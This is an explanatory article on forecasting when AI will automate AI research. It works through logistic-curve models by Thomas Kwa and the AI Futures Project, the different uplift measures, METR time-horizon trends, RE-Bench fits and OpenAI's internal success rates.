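# Forecasting the automation of AI research with logistic curves, and how parameter uncertainty spreads the dates

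## What is being forecast, and the terms the models use

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research and development, the work that produces new AI systems, and several forecasters have tried to estimate when they will do nearly all of it. The date matters because AI that speeds up this work also brings forward better AI, which would speed it up further. One family of forecasts assumes that the automated share of the work follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly from near zero, climbs fastest around the halfway mark and levels off at a ceiling. The forecaster estimates the current automated share and how fast it is rising, then uses the curve to find the date when the share will cross a threshold such as 99%.

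Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems' capabilities, built a compact forecast of this kind in February 2026 and described it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He simplified a much larger model that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had presented two months earlier in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The group has since revised its work, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added an even simpler shortcut.

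### The work, and the share of it that AI does

AI research and development is the work an AI company's staff do to make the next system better than the last. In a later note on productivity at the AI company Anthropic, Kwa (2026) puts coding at half of a researcher's time, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and counts thinking, writing, experiments and communication as the rest. Besides labour, research needs computer chips to run experiments. A researcher with ten good ideas and enough chips to test two of them can't test the other eight by writing code faster.

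The automation fraction, f, is the share of this work that AI systems can do without humans, from 0 to 1. Kwa guessed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026. The fraction is most naturally read as a share of hours, meaning how much of the time researchers spent on their tasks before AI went to work that AI can now do.

People change what they do once AI is available. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes AI's uplift on old tasks (those of a typical working day before AI), its uplift on new tasks (those people choose knowing that they can use AI), and its uplift in the value of their work. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build, in an hour, a tool that draws the dependencies between the tasks in a project. Building it by hand would have taken three days, so nobody would have done it. The uplift on that new task is very large, but the value of the researcher's output barely changes. Kwa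 mentions a tool like this among the barely useful code that his colleagues at METR now generate. When a survey asks staff how much faster AI makes them, their answers can reflect any of the three quantities, depending on how each person interprets the question.

### Effective compute and time horizon

To project f forward, a forecaster needs a measure of how capable AI is. The usual measure is effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, S. S measures how much more capability a given amount of computing power yields because algorithms have improved. If a company needed 100 units of computing power last year to train a model to a certain benchmark score and needs 20 today, its software efficiency has grown fivefold. If its computing power has also grown 2.6-fold, its effective compute has grown thirteenfold. Kwa's model starts from these two growth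 rates.

That example depends on which benchmark is chosen. The AI Futures Project concedes that effective compute has no definition until someone picks a capability metric, because software efficiency compares the computing power needed to reach equal capability. The group also increasingly doubts that a single quantity of training compute determines what a model can do. By default, its website now shows the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The group treats the index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, so every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

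Time horizon measures capability as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR devised it to put very easy and very hard tests on one scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the researchers graded each task by how long it takes a human expert, from a few seconds for some software chores to a full day for research problems. The horizon does not measure how long the AI runs. It depends heavily on the stated probability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%.

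### Three measures of speed-up

People use a multiplier, such as "3x", to describe how much AI helps researchers, but it can refer to at least three different quantities. For example, a company might have 100 researchers and AI that covers 90% of the work.

Parallel uplift is how many times larger the workforce would have to be to produce the same output without AI. Kwa assumes that AI does its share of the work so quickly that only the human share takes time. If AI does nine tenths of the work, all 100 researchers can work on the remaining tenth, which then has ten times as many people on it as before. The company produces as much as 1,000 researchers would without AI, so the parallel uplift is 10. In general it is 1/(1−f), where f is the fraction of the work that AI does.

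A thousand researchers get results less than ten times as fast as a hundred do, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. Serial uplift is how many times faster each worker would have to be to match the gain from adding workers. The AI Futures Project takes it to be about the square root of parallel uplift, so a parallel uplift of 10 gives a serial uplift of about 3.2.

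Overall acceleration is how many times faster AI progress as a whole runs because of AI help. It counts computing power among the inputs, since faster workers still have to wait for chips. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has suggested estimating it by raising serial uplift to the power 0.55, and Kwa adopts this rule for his own comparison. Under that rule, the company's progress runs 1.9 times as fast as it would without AI.

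| Automation fraction | Parallel uplift | Serial uplift | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 100 | 10 | 3.5 |

The table combines assumptions from three sources, and each step is a judgement. The last step is the most disputed. Anthropic has estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift of about 40x, ten times the roughly 4x it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this estimate because, if the 4x means serial uplift, 40x should yield much more than a doubling. Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 would give about 7.6x, while a result of 2x requires an exponent of about 0.19. An older rule of thumb, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, converts 3x labour into roughly 1.6x overall progress, with a range of 1.4x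 to 1.8x depending on how much computing power limits progress. The 0.55 exponent gives 1.8x for the same input.

Confusing the measures seriously distorts a forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 1.7x, which they warn is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7x more productive. By the table's rules, an overall acceleration of 1.7x corresponds to a serial uplift of 2.6x, a parallel uplift of nearly 7x and an automation fraction (f) of about 85%. Anyone who mistook the 1.7x for parallel uplift would set f at 41% and start the curve too low.

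The estimate of 1.7x comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, which also shows how widely the measures can differ. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the 12x were a true serial uplift, Greenblatt's rule would predict a speed-up of nearly 4x. Part of the gap arises because the benchmark figure averages over a year, while the poll concerns the newest model. The rest could come from inflated self-reports, from staff rating themselves on new tasks, or from a tighter limit on computing power than Greenblatt assumes, and the two figures alone aren't enough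 to tell which.

### Three endpoints

Kwa forecasts when f reaches 99%, because he assumes that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would choose. AI counts as an Automated Coder if the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts as a Superhuman AI Researcher if a company would rather rely on it alone, without human researchers, than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

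AI could reach one of these milestones without the others. If coding fills half of a researcher's time, an AI that did all the coding and nothing else would automate half the work, far short of 99%. Or the last 1% might be deciding which experiments are worth running, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A company might value that skill so highly that it would keep its best people over an AI that did everything else. Kwa does not model taste separately from engineering. He treats his date as relevant to the arrival of an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, without distinguishing the two.

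The published dates differ accordingly. Kwa's median for 99% automation was 2032. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put his median for the Automated Coder at November 2027, and he gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, about a year after the Automated Coder. By November, after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, all thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 in August was therefore for an earlier milestone than his forecast of 2027 in November.

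Loose use of the word "timelines" makes this worse. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists half a dozen things people may mean by it, from the arrival of a system with particular capabilities to the point at which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The AI Futures Project also forecasts two later milestones: AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at virtually all of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Sceptics have usually doubted the next step, where progress may depend on collecting data in fields outside AI, so faster AI research at Anthropic gives them no reason to change their minds. The objection seems right, but it doesn't affect forecasts of the three research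 endpoints.

### From large models to small ones

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, Kwa's model has 8, and the uplift model of August 2026 has 3. Kwa wanted a model that people could understand and that depended less on any one doubtful input. In the AI Futures Model, changing a single parameter, which governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizon was too poorly defined to estimate that parameter well. Lifland and colleagues came to a similar view of their own model. They were not sure that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, but they could at least guess what coding speed-up would. Their uplift model extrapolates that speed-up directly and gives similar dates to the full model. Kwa's model leaves out research taste, so it can't be used to estimate how fast progress would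 be after a Superhuman AI Researcher exists.

### The condition, and how to read the dates

All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it had been unclear about this, because its supplementary materials implied an allowance for slowdowns while some authors assumed none. It now forecasts what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kwa likewise expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The assumption may not hold, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. If companies or governments did slow development, a missed date would not show that the model was wrong. Anyone estimating the probability that the event will actually happen by a given year therefore has to allow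 separately for a slowdown.

Forecasters usually summarise their uncertainty with three dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The 10th percentile is the date by which that chance is only 10%, so an arrival before it would be surprisingly early. The 90th percentile is the date by which the chance has reached 90%, which leaves one chance in ten that the event comes later still or never. Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the Automated Coder in August 2026:

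| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three work together and use the same model, each with his own parameter estimates and his own adjustments to the result. Their early dates fall within five months of each other and their medians within about two years, but their late dates span forty years.

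## How a logistic curve yields an arrival date

A little algebra turns today's automation fraction and its rate of increase into an arrival date. It also explains some features of the published forecasts that look odd at first, such as the long wait between 90% and 99% automation.

### A curve that becomes a line

The standard logistic function turns any number x into a fraction between 0 and 1:

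f = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here e is about 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. When x is 0, f is exactly one half. When x is 1, f is 73%, and when x is −1, f is 27%. As x grows further, e^(−x) shrinks towards zero and f approaches 100% without ever getting there. (Some forecasters use a version with a different ceiling.)

An S-curve is hard to extend by eye, because its early part looks like any other gentle upward bend. Forecasters therefore undo the formula. They divide the share of the work that AI can do by the share that it can't, f/(1−f). This ratio is the odds, and for the function above it equals e^x. Its natural logarithm, the logit, is therefore x itself:

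logit f = ln(f/(1−f)) = x

If x rises by the same amount r every year, the logit does too, so its graph against time is a straight line with slope r.

| Automation fraction | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| 37.5% | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 73% | 2.7 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 6.91 |

Going from 50% to 90% automation multiplies the odds by 9, which adds 2.2 logits. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11, which adds 2.4 logits. At a constant slope, the second step therefore takes longer, even though it covers 9 percentage points rather than 40. This is because the share of work left to people shrinks fivefold in the first step, from half to a tenth, and tenfold in the second. Another tenfold cut, to 99.9% automation, takes 2.3 more logits. The curve never reaches 100%, so anyone using it has to pick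 a lower threshold.

The same assumption also determines how fast the automation fraction grows. Its rate of increase is r × f × (1−f), where r is the slope, f is the share already automated, and 1−f is the share still to be automated. With a slope of 0.9 logits a year, f rises at 22 percentage points a year when it is at 50%, 8 points a year at 90%, and less than 1 point a year at 99%.

Forecasters used this method on other technologies long before AI. *Macrodynamics of Technological Change* (Peterka, 1977) describes how Fisher and Pry collected 17 cases of a new product displacing an old one and plotted the odds on a logarithmic scale against time. The points fell very close to straight lines. Fisher and Pry summarised each case by its takeover time, the number of years the new product takes to go from 10% to 90% of the market, a rise of 4.4 logits. Synthetic rubber had a takeover time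 of 58 years, or a slope of 0.08 logits a year. A new kind of steel furnace took 10.5 years to displace the open hearth, a slope of 0.42. The rubber data deviated most from the line because of the large effort to promote synthetic rubber during the Second World War.

Peterka stresses that the regularity is in market shares, because all sorts of outside events disturb total production. That is mildly encouraging for a forecast of the automation fraction, which is also a share. But Fisher and Pry had sales figures, and nobody has a comparable count of how much AI research AI can do. Their list also shows how a line can mislead. It put the halfway point for plastic replacing metal in cars at 1981, which was in the future when Peterka wrote, but cars are still mostly metal by weight.

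### From the line to a date

Suppose the automation fraction is f0 at time t0, and the forecaster wants the time t* at which it will reach f*. The line has to climb from logit f0 to logit f*, and it climbs r logits a year. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the wait:

t* = t0 + (logit f* − logit f0)/r

The midpoint of Kwa's range for f in January 2026 is 37.5%, or −0.51 logits, and 99% is 4.60 logits, so the line must rise 5.11 logits. The midpoints of his other ranges imply a slope of about 0.9 logits a year, as calculated below. At that rate, the line reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in September 2031. It passes 50% in July 2026 and 90% in January 2029, so going from 90% to 99% takes nearly half of the 5.7 years.

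This is within about a year of the 2032 median from Kwa's full simulation. Unlike the straight line, the simulation draws its inputs at random, slows the growth of computing power after 2029 and allows automation to speed up research.

The arrival date is more sensitive to errors in the slope than to errors in the starting fraction. Starting from 25% instead of 37.5% delays the date by about eight months, and starting from 50% brings it forward by about seven. An error in the slope changes the length of the entire wait. If the slope is half as steep, the wait grows from 5.7 years to 11.3, and 99% automation arrives in 2037. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend more of it estimating how fast the fraction is rising than where it stands today. The slope is also harder to estimate, because it requires at least two measurements made in the same way at different times.

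### Time or effective compute on the horizontal axis

So far x has risen steadily with the calendar. Kwa instead made it depend on how capable AI is. In his METR note, the logit of f is a straight line in the natural logarithm of effective compute, E:

logit f = v × (ln E − ln E½)

E½ is the effective compute of an AI that can automate half of the work, and v, the automation velocity, is the number of logits gained when ln E rises by one. Moving f from 50% to 73%, a gain of one logit, requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa put 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so this factor is between 4.5 and 67. The text of the note's first version described the curve as a function of software efficiency alone, although the formula already included computing power. METR (2026) has since corrected the wording.

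If effective compute grows by the same factor g every year, ln E is itself a straight line in time. The two kinds of curve then coincide, and the slope is

r = v × ln g

Effective compute in Kwa's model starts out growing thirteenfold a year, and ln 13 is 2.56. Dividing that by 2.85, the middle of Kwa's range for 1/v, gives the 0.9.

Curves drawn against time and against effective compute give different dates once growth in effective compute changes pace. Starting from 37.5%, effective compute has to increase about two-million-fold before AI can do 99% of the work, however long that takes. If computing power only doubles each year from the start of 2029, which is close to what Kwa assumes, the slope drops from 0.90 to 0.81 logits a year and 99% automation moves from September to December 2031. If computing power stopped growing in 2029 while software kept improving fivefold a year, the slope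 would drop to 0.56 and the date would move to April 2033. Even that date is probably too early, because researchers need chips to test ideas for better software. A curve drawn against time would give September 2031 in every case, because it has no term for computing power.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates an AI company's revenue to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. It models revenue as a function of capability rather than the date, and gives the same reason, that the forecast can then reflect slower data-centre construction or faster research. The drawback of using effective compute is that it depends on the choice of benchmark, whereas everybody agrees on the date. Using the date is simpler and probably does little harm in a forecast of a year or two, because companies have already ordered most of their chips for that period. But a forecast that uses the date and reaches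 into the 2030s implicitly assumes that investment will keep growing as it has.

### Why a logistic, and what its tail implies

Kwa writes in the METR note that a logistic curve is the simplest function that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, and gives this as one of two reasons for choosing it.

That reason is one of convenience, and other curves would also work. An obvious alternative is the cumulative normal distribution, the S-curve that describes what share of people are below a given height. If it has the same midpoint as the logistic and the same steepness there, the two differ by less than half a percentage point one logit above the midpoint. But the normal curve gets from 50% to 99% in about four fifths of the distance, so at 0.9 logits a year it reaches 99% a year earlier. Kwa and the AI Futures Project both place AI around the halfway mark in 2026, and data from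 there can't show which curve is right near 99%.

His other reason concerns the tail directly. Once AI does more than half of the research, he expects each unit of progress in capability to automate a constant fraction of the work that remains, and a logistic curve behaves roughly like that. Writing out the human share shows how:

1 − f = 1/(1 + (E/E½)^v)

When E is much larger than E½, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the human share is close to (E/E½)^(−v). This is a power law, so each time effective compute grows by a given factor, the human share shrinks by a fixed factor. With 1/v at 2.85, a tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the human share by about 55%.

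The fraction of remaining human work removed becomes nearly constant only at a higher level of automation than Kwa's wording suggests. The same tenfold increase removes 38% of the remaining work starting from 50% automation, 53% from 90%, and 55% from 99%. His intuition therefore fits the curve well when automation is above 90%, but only loosely between 50% and 90%.

Whether real research has a tail like this depends on how much its tasks vary in difficulty. If AI automates each task once effective compute passes that task's threshold, then f tracks how many thresholds compute has passed. When v is small, the thresholds are far apart and AI that has mastered most of the work still needs enormous improvements to master the rest, whereas a large v means that most tasks are automated at about the same time. The AI Futures Project treats this as an open question, and one parameter in its model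 sets whether coding has a long tail of tasks that AI can't do or is automated more or less all at once.

The error of language models in predicting text falls roughly as a power of training compute, which makes a power-law tail less arbitrary. But this is weak evidence, because predicting text is a single task that researchers can score on billions of examples, while the last few per cent of research work might consist of a few activities that have little in common with the rest, such as deciding what to work on.

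### The three-parameter uplift model

The shortcut that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026 makes no use of an automation fraction. They extrapolate coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to an AI company's software engineers, and they consider this the best simple way of predicting the Automated Coder. The model takes three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's medians were:

- coding uplift today: 2x
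- time for (uplift − 1) to double: 5 months
- uplift when the Automated Coder arrives: 20x

He based the first two on staff surveys, an experiment and other researchers' judgement.

Engineers without AI have an uplift of 1, so subtracting 1 from the uplift gives AI's contribution. At an uplift of 2x, AI adds as much as the engineers produce alone. Because this contribution doubles, rather than the total uplift, uplift rises from 2x to 3x over the first five months.

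| Date | Uplift − 1 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 1 | 2x |
| January 2027 | 2 | 3x |
| June 2027 | 4 | 5x |
| November 2027 | 8 | 9x |
| April 2028 | 16 | 17x |
| May 2028 | 19 | 20x |

The last row can be calculated without the others by dividing the target by the starting value and counting the doublings. The contribution has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19) = 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. If uplift itself doubled every five months, it would reach 20x in January 2028, so forecasting without subtracting 1 from uplift would give a date more than four months too early.

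The AI Futures Project justifies exponential growth only as a reasonable default for many quantities in AI and a rough match to its own past estimates of uplift. Combining this model with Kwa's gives another reason to expect exponential growth.

### Exponential uplift is logistic automation

Kwa's link between automation and uplift is a special case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Suppose a fraction f of some work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was. The whole then takes (1−f) + f/s of the time it used to take, so the speed-up is

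1/((1−f) + f/s)

Making the automated part faster gives diminishing returns. If AI does 95% of the work ten times as fast as people, the overall speed-up is 6.9x, and at a hundred times as fast it is 16.8x. The speed-up can't exceed 20x, because people still do their 5% at the old speed. Kwa ignores the time that automated work takes, so the term f/s disappears and his uplift is 1/(1−f).

Subtracting 1 from both sides gives

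uplift − 1 = 1/(1−f) − 1 = f/(1−f)

The right-hand side is the odds, whose logarithm rises in a straight line when f follows a logistic curve. Under Kwa's assumption, Lifland and colleagues are therefore extrapolating the odds, and f is logistic in time with a ceiling of 100% if and only if (uplift − 1) doubles at regular intervals. The slope of the line is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, so a doubling every 5 months gives a slope of 1.66 logits a year.

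An uplift of 2x corresponds to an automation fraction of 50%, and 20x corresponds to 95%. The arrival-date formula then gives (2.94 − 0)/1.66 = 1.77 years, the same 21 months as before. Kwa's endpoint of 99% corresponds to an uplift of 100x. With Kokotajlo's starting point and doubling time, other thresholds give these dates:

| Uplift at arrival | Automation fraction | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
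|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20x | 95% | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 32x | 96.9% | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 100x | 99% | 6.63 | 33 | May 2029 |

The 32x figure is the median uplift at the Automated Coder milestone in the full AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues lowered it to 20x for the simple version because the full model leaves out the possibility of using AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people. That adjustment is a guess, but it moves the date by only four months. Even a fivefold error in the threshold would move the date by only a year, because the date depends on the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold.

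Kwa and Kokotajlo agree almost exactly on how far automation had got by August 2026, though Kwa was describing all of AI research and Kokotajlo only coding. Kwa's central values start at 37.5% in January 2026 and, at 0.9 logits a year, reach 51% by the middle of August. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x for August implies 50%. From there, Kwa's slope on the logit scale leads to 99% in September 2031 and Kokotajlo's to 99% in May 2029. Nearly all of this gap comes from the difference in slope, some of which may be real if coding is easier to automate than the rest of research.

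### How far the translation holds

Lifland and colleagues describe coding uplift as a speed-up for engineers, which might mean serial uplift, whereas Kwa's 1/(1−f) is parallel uplift. If their figures are serial, and serial uplift is the square root of parallel uplift, then 2x means a parallel uplift of 4x and an automation fraction of 75%, and 20x means 400x and 99.75%. Exponential growth in serial uplift is no longer exactly logistic in f. A true logistic curve that started at 75% and initially raised serial uplift at Kokotajlo's rate would have a slope of 2.2 logits a year and reach 99.75% in October 2028, five months after the simple model's date. The choice between serial and parallel uplift therefore affects the automation fraction implied by a given uplift much more than the date the threshold is reached.

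A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post raises a more basic objection, asking why any speed-up should make a company willing to fire all its programmers, since multiplying zero output still gives zero. Under Kwa's assumptions, the commenter is right. At 95% automation, people still do 5% of the work, and if AI can't do that 5% at all, a company without engineers would finish no software. The company would never prefer to lose them, whether the speed-up was 20x or 1,000x. Because a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% never reaches that ceiling, it never strictly produces an Automated Coder.

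The full AI Futures Model avoids this by setting the ceiling slightly above 100%, so that AI reaches the last coding task at a finite level of effective compute. Uplift stays finite there because automated work still takes some time. With f at 1, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of s, the factor by which AI speeds up the tasks it automates. The Automated Coder therefore arrives in that model when AI can do every coding task, and 32x is the uplift the model calculates at that point. The 20x in the simple version stands in for the same event. Translating it into 95% automation is correct under Kwa's assumptions, but it doesn't mean that Lifland and colleagues expect people to be doing a twentieth of the coding when the Automated Coder arrives.

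In the full model, the higher ceiling also makes the doubling time of (uplift − 1) shorten as AI approaches the Automated Coder, though the AI Futures Project finds that growth is close to exponential well before then. This shortening is probably part of why Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, November 2027, is six months earlier than the date the simple model gives with his inputs.

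## Setting the parameters from task-completion data

The arrival-date formula needs a starting fraction and a slope, which researchers can't observe directly. They can observe whether an AI finishes a particular task, and forecasters have used such results in two ways. Some convert success rates into a time horizon, extend its trend, and estimate how long the horizon must be before AI can automate research. Others fit an S-curve directly to scores or success rates.

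### From success rates to a time horizon

The first approach is based on a method from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al.), which METR published in March 2025. The researchers assembled 170 tasks in software and research engineering, from single steps that take a second to projects that take 30 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times skilled professionals took to complete it, and used their own estimates for the 21 tasks that no human had attempted. Each AI model tried each task about eight times. For tasks with a continuous score, the team set a pass mark based on human performance, so every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

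For each model, they fitted a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and the regression finds the values of h and β that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same shape as Kwa's automation curve, with task length in place of effective compute.

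The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon determines β. A success rate of 80% is 1.39 logits, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of e^(1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found it to be roughly five times shorter, which implies a β of about 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 64% of one-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% horizon of 27 minutes imply a flatter curve, with a β of 0.58.

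The same formula connects the two approaches. If h doubles at regular intervals and β stays constant, the success rate on tasks of any fixed length follows a logistic curve over time, with a slope of β × ln 2 divided by the doubling time. If β is 0.86 and h doubles every 3.6 months, success should rise by 0.17 logits a month, or by 0.11 with the flatter curve of Claude Opus 4.5.

### The trend, and where it stands

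Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. They trusted this slope more than any single model's horizon, because if the suite contains tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, which shifts the line upwards without changing its slope.

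The paper then extends the line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, because a new employee needs about that long to become productive. Reaching it from 110 minutes takes 6.5 doublings. The first version of the paper put the date between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. The revised version, which includes o3, gives a central estimate of mid-2029 and an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

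That interval is narrow because it covers only noise in the data and choices of statistical method. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty is instead about whether the trend will change and whether results on these tasks carry over to real work. They noticed that o3 was already above the trend line. They wrote that if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, the one-month horizon had an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

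The faster trend did continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated task suite of early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. But the measurements were getting less reliable, because the best models could do nearly all the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress even at the faster rate.

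METR responded by adding much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published the new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 40 hours at Astra's release in September 2026 would reach one month after 2.1 doublings, in April 2027. That is more than a year before the start of the 80% interval in the revised paper. The extrapolation method worked well, but the slope fitted to six years of data was too shallow.

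### The missing link to automation

A horizon of a month or a year doesn't correspond to any particular automation fraction, so to get a date for automated coding, the forecaster has to assume how long a horizon is needed. In the AI Futures Model, the median horizon required for the Automated Coder is about 125 years of human work.

No software task in METR's suite takes nearly that long, and the figure isn't meant as the length of an actual assignment. METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones, so a forecaster who thinks AI will do worse on real work can allow for this by requiring a very long horizon on the clean tasks. For this reason, Eli Lifland required a horizon of 10 years for a "superhuman coder", a forerunner of the Automated Coder, in the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027* in April 2025. His co-author Nikola Jurkovic required a month and a half.

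Starting from Astra's 40 hours in September 2026, the choice of requirement moves the date by years:

| Horizon required | Doublings needed | Date if doubling every 3.6 months | Date if doubling every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.1 | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 1.5 months | 2.6 | June 2027 | March 2028 |
| 10 years | 9.0 | May 2029 | October 2031 |
| 125 years | 12.6 | June 2030 | November 2033 |

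These dates use the 50% horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic stated their requirements at 80% reliability, which adds two to three and a half doublings, or 7 to 12 months at the faster rate. The table also uses a constant doubling time. Horizons might instead grow faster than exponentially, as the AI Futures Model allows, or level off, as in a sigmoid refitted to METR's data.

Kwa objects that the 125-year figure has little empirical basis, and he has sketched a way to estimate the link between time horizon and automation from data. He supposes that AI could do at most 20% of AI research at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, the second figure being based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that having AI was then worth having 1.6 times as many software engineers. On these figures, the automated fraction rose by 0.88 logits while the time horizon grew about eightfold. If every further eightfold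 increase adds another 0.88 logits, AI will reach 95% automation when its horizon is 14 years. Kwa regards automating 95% of all AI research as roughly equivalent to automating all of the coding.

This argument has a better basis than a bare guess, but its estimate is not yet more reliable because it depends heavily on an uplift that nobody has measured well. The AI Futures Project told Kwa that the uplift of 1.6 was out of date and should have been 1.8. This raises the fraction at the start of 2026 from 37.5% to 44%, so each eightfold increase in the horizon adds 1.16 logits and less of the curve remains. With everything else unchanged, raising the uplift by 0.2 cuts the required horizon by a factor of 13, from 14 years to about one. Linking horizons to automation reliably would require several measurements of automation, made in the same way, over a period in which horizons grew a great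 deal.

### The fit to RE-Bench

The second method in the *AI 2027* timelines forecast began with RE-Bench, a benchmark closer to the work of AI research. It consists of seven difficult research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of machine-learning code run faster, and METR gives people eight hours for each. A score of 1.0 matches the reference solution. The forecasters fitted a logistic curve to AI scores over time, estimated when AI would reach the top of the benchmark, and then added time for the gaps between doing well on RE-Bench and doing the real job.

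A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the forecast and its code in 2025. One of his criticisms was that the forecasters had chosen the date for saturating RE-Bench by judgement instead of taking it from the logistic fit. He also objected to how they had set the curve's ceiling.

The ceiling matters a great deal when the scores are still low. Suppose the best score rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in a year. Three logistic curves that pass through both points have very different futures:

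| Assumed ceiling | Further time to reach a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | never |
| 1.0 | 2.7 years |
| 1.5 | 1.6 years |

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, defended both choices. On the ceiling, he said it made no sense to give weight to a curve that levels off at 0.5 when the reference solutions score 1.0 and higher scores seem possible. He was right, because a statistical fit to early data doesn't account for the scores the benchmark allows. On the date, he said he strongly favoured adjusting a quantitative model by intuition.

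Adjusting the fit is also defensible, but an adjusted curve is no longer evidence for the date. Readers who saw the graph would reasonably have thought that the data had produced the forecast. Lifland accepted that the write-up should have made the adjustment clear. He also agreed with titotal that the RE-Bench dates fitted poorly with the forecast's time horizons, and said it was plausible that the benchmark should not have been in the model. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for the errors he found, but maintained that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility.

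### OpenAI's internal success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. These internal figures show how AI performs on the tasks that researchers actually give it, which benchmarks don't show. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

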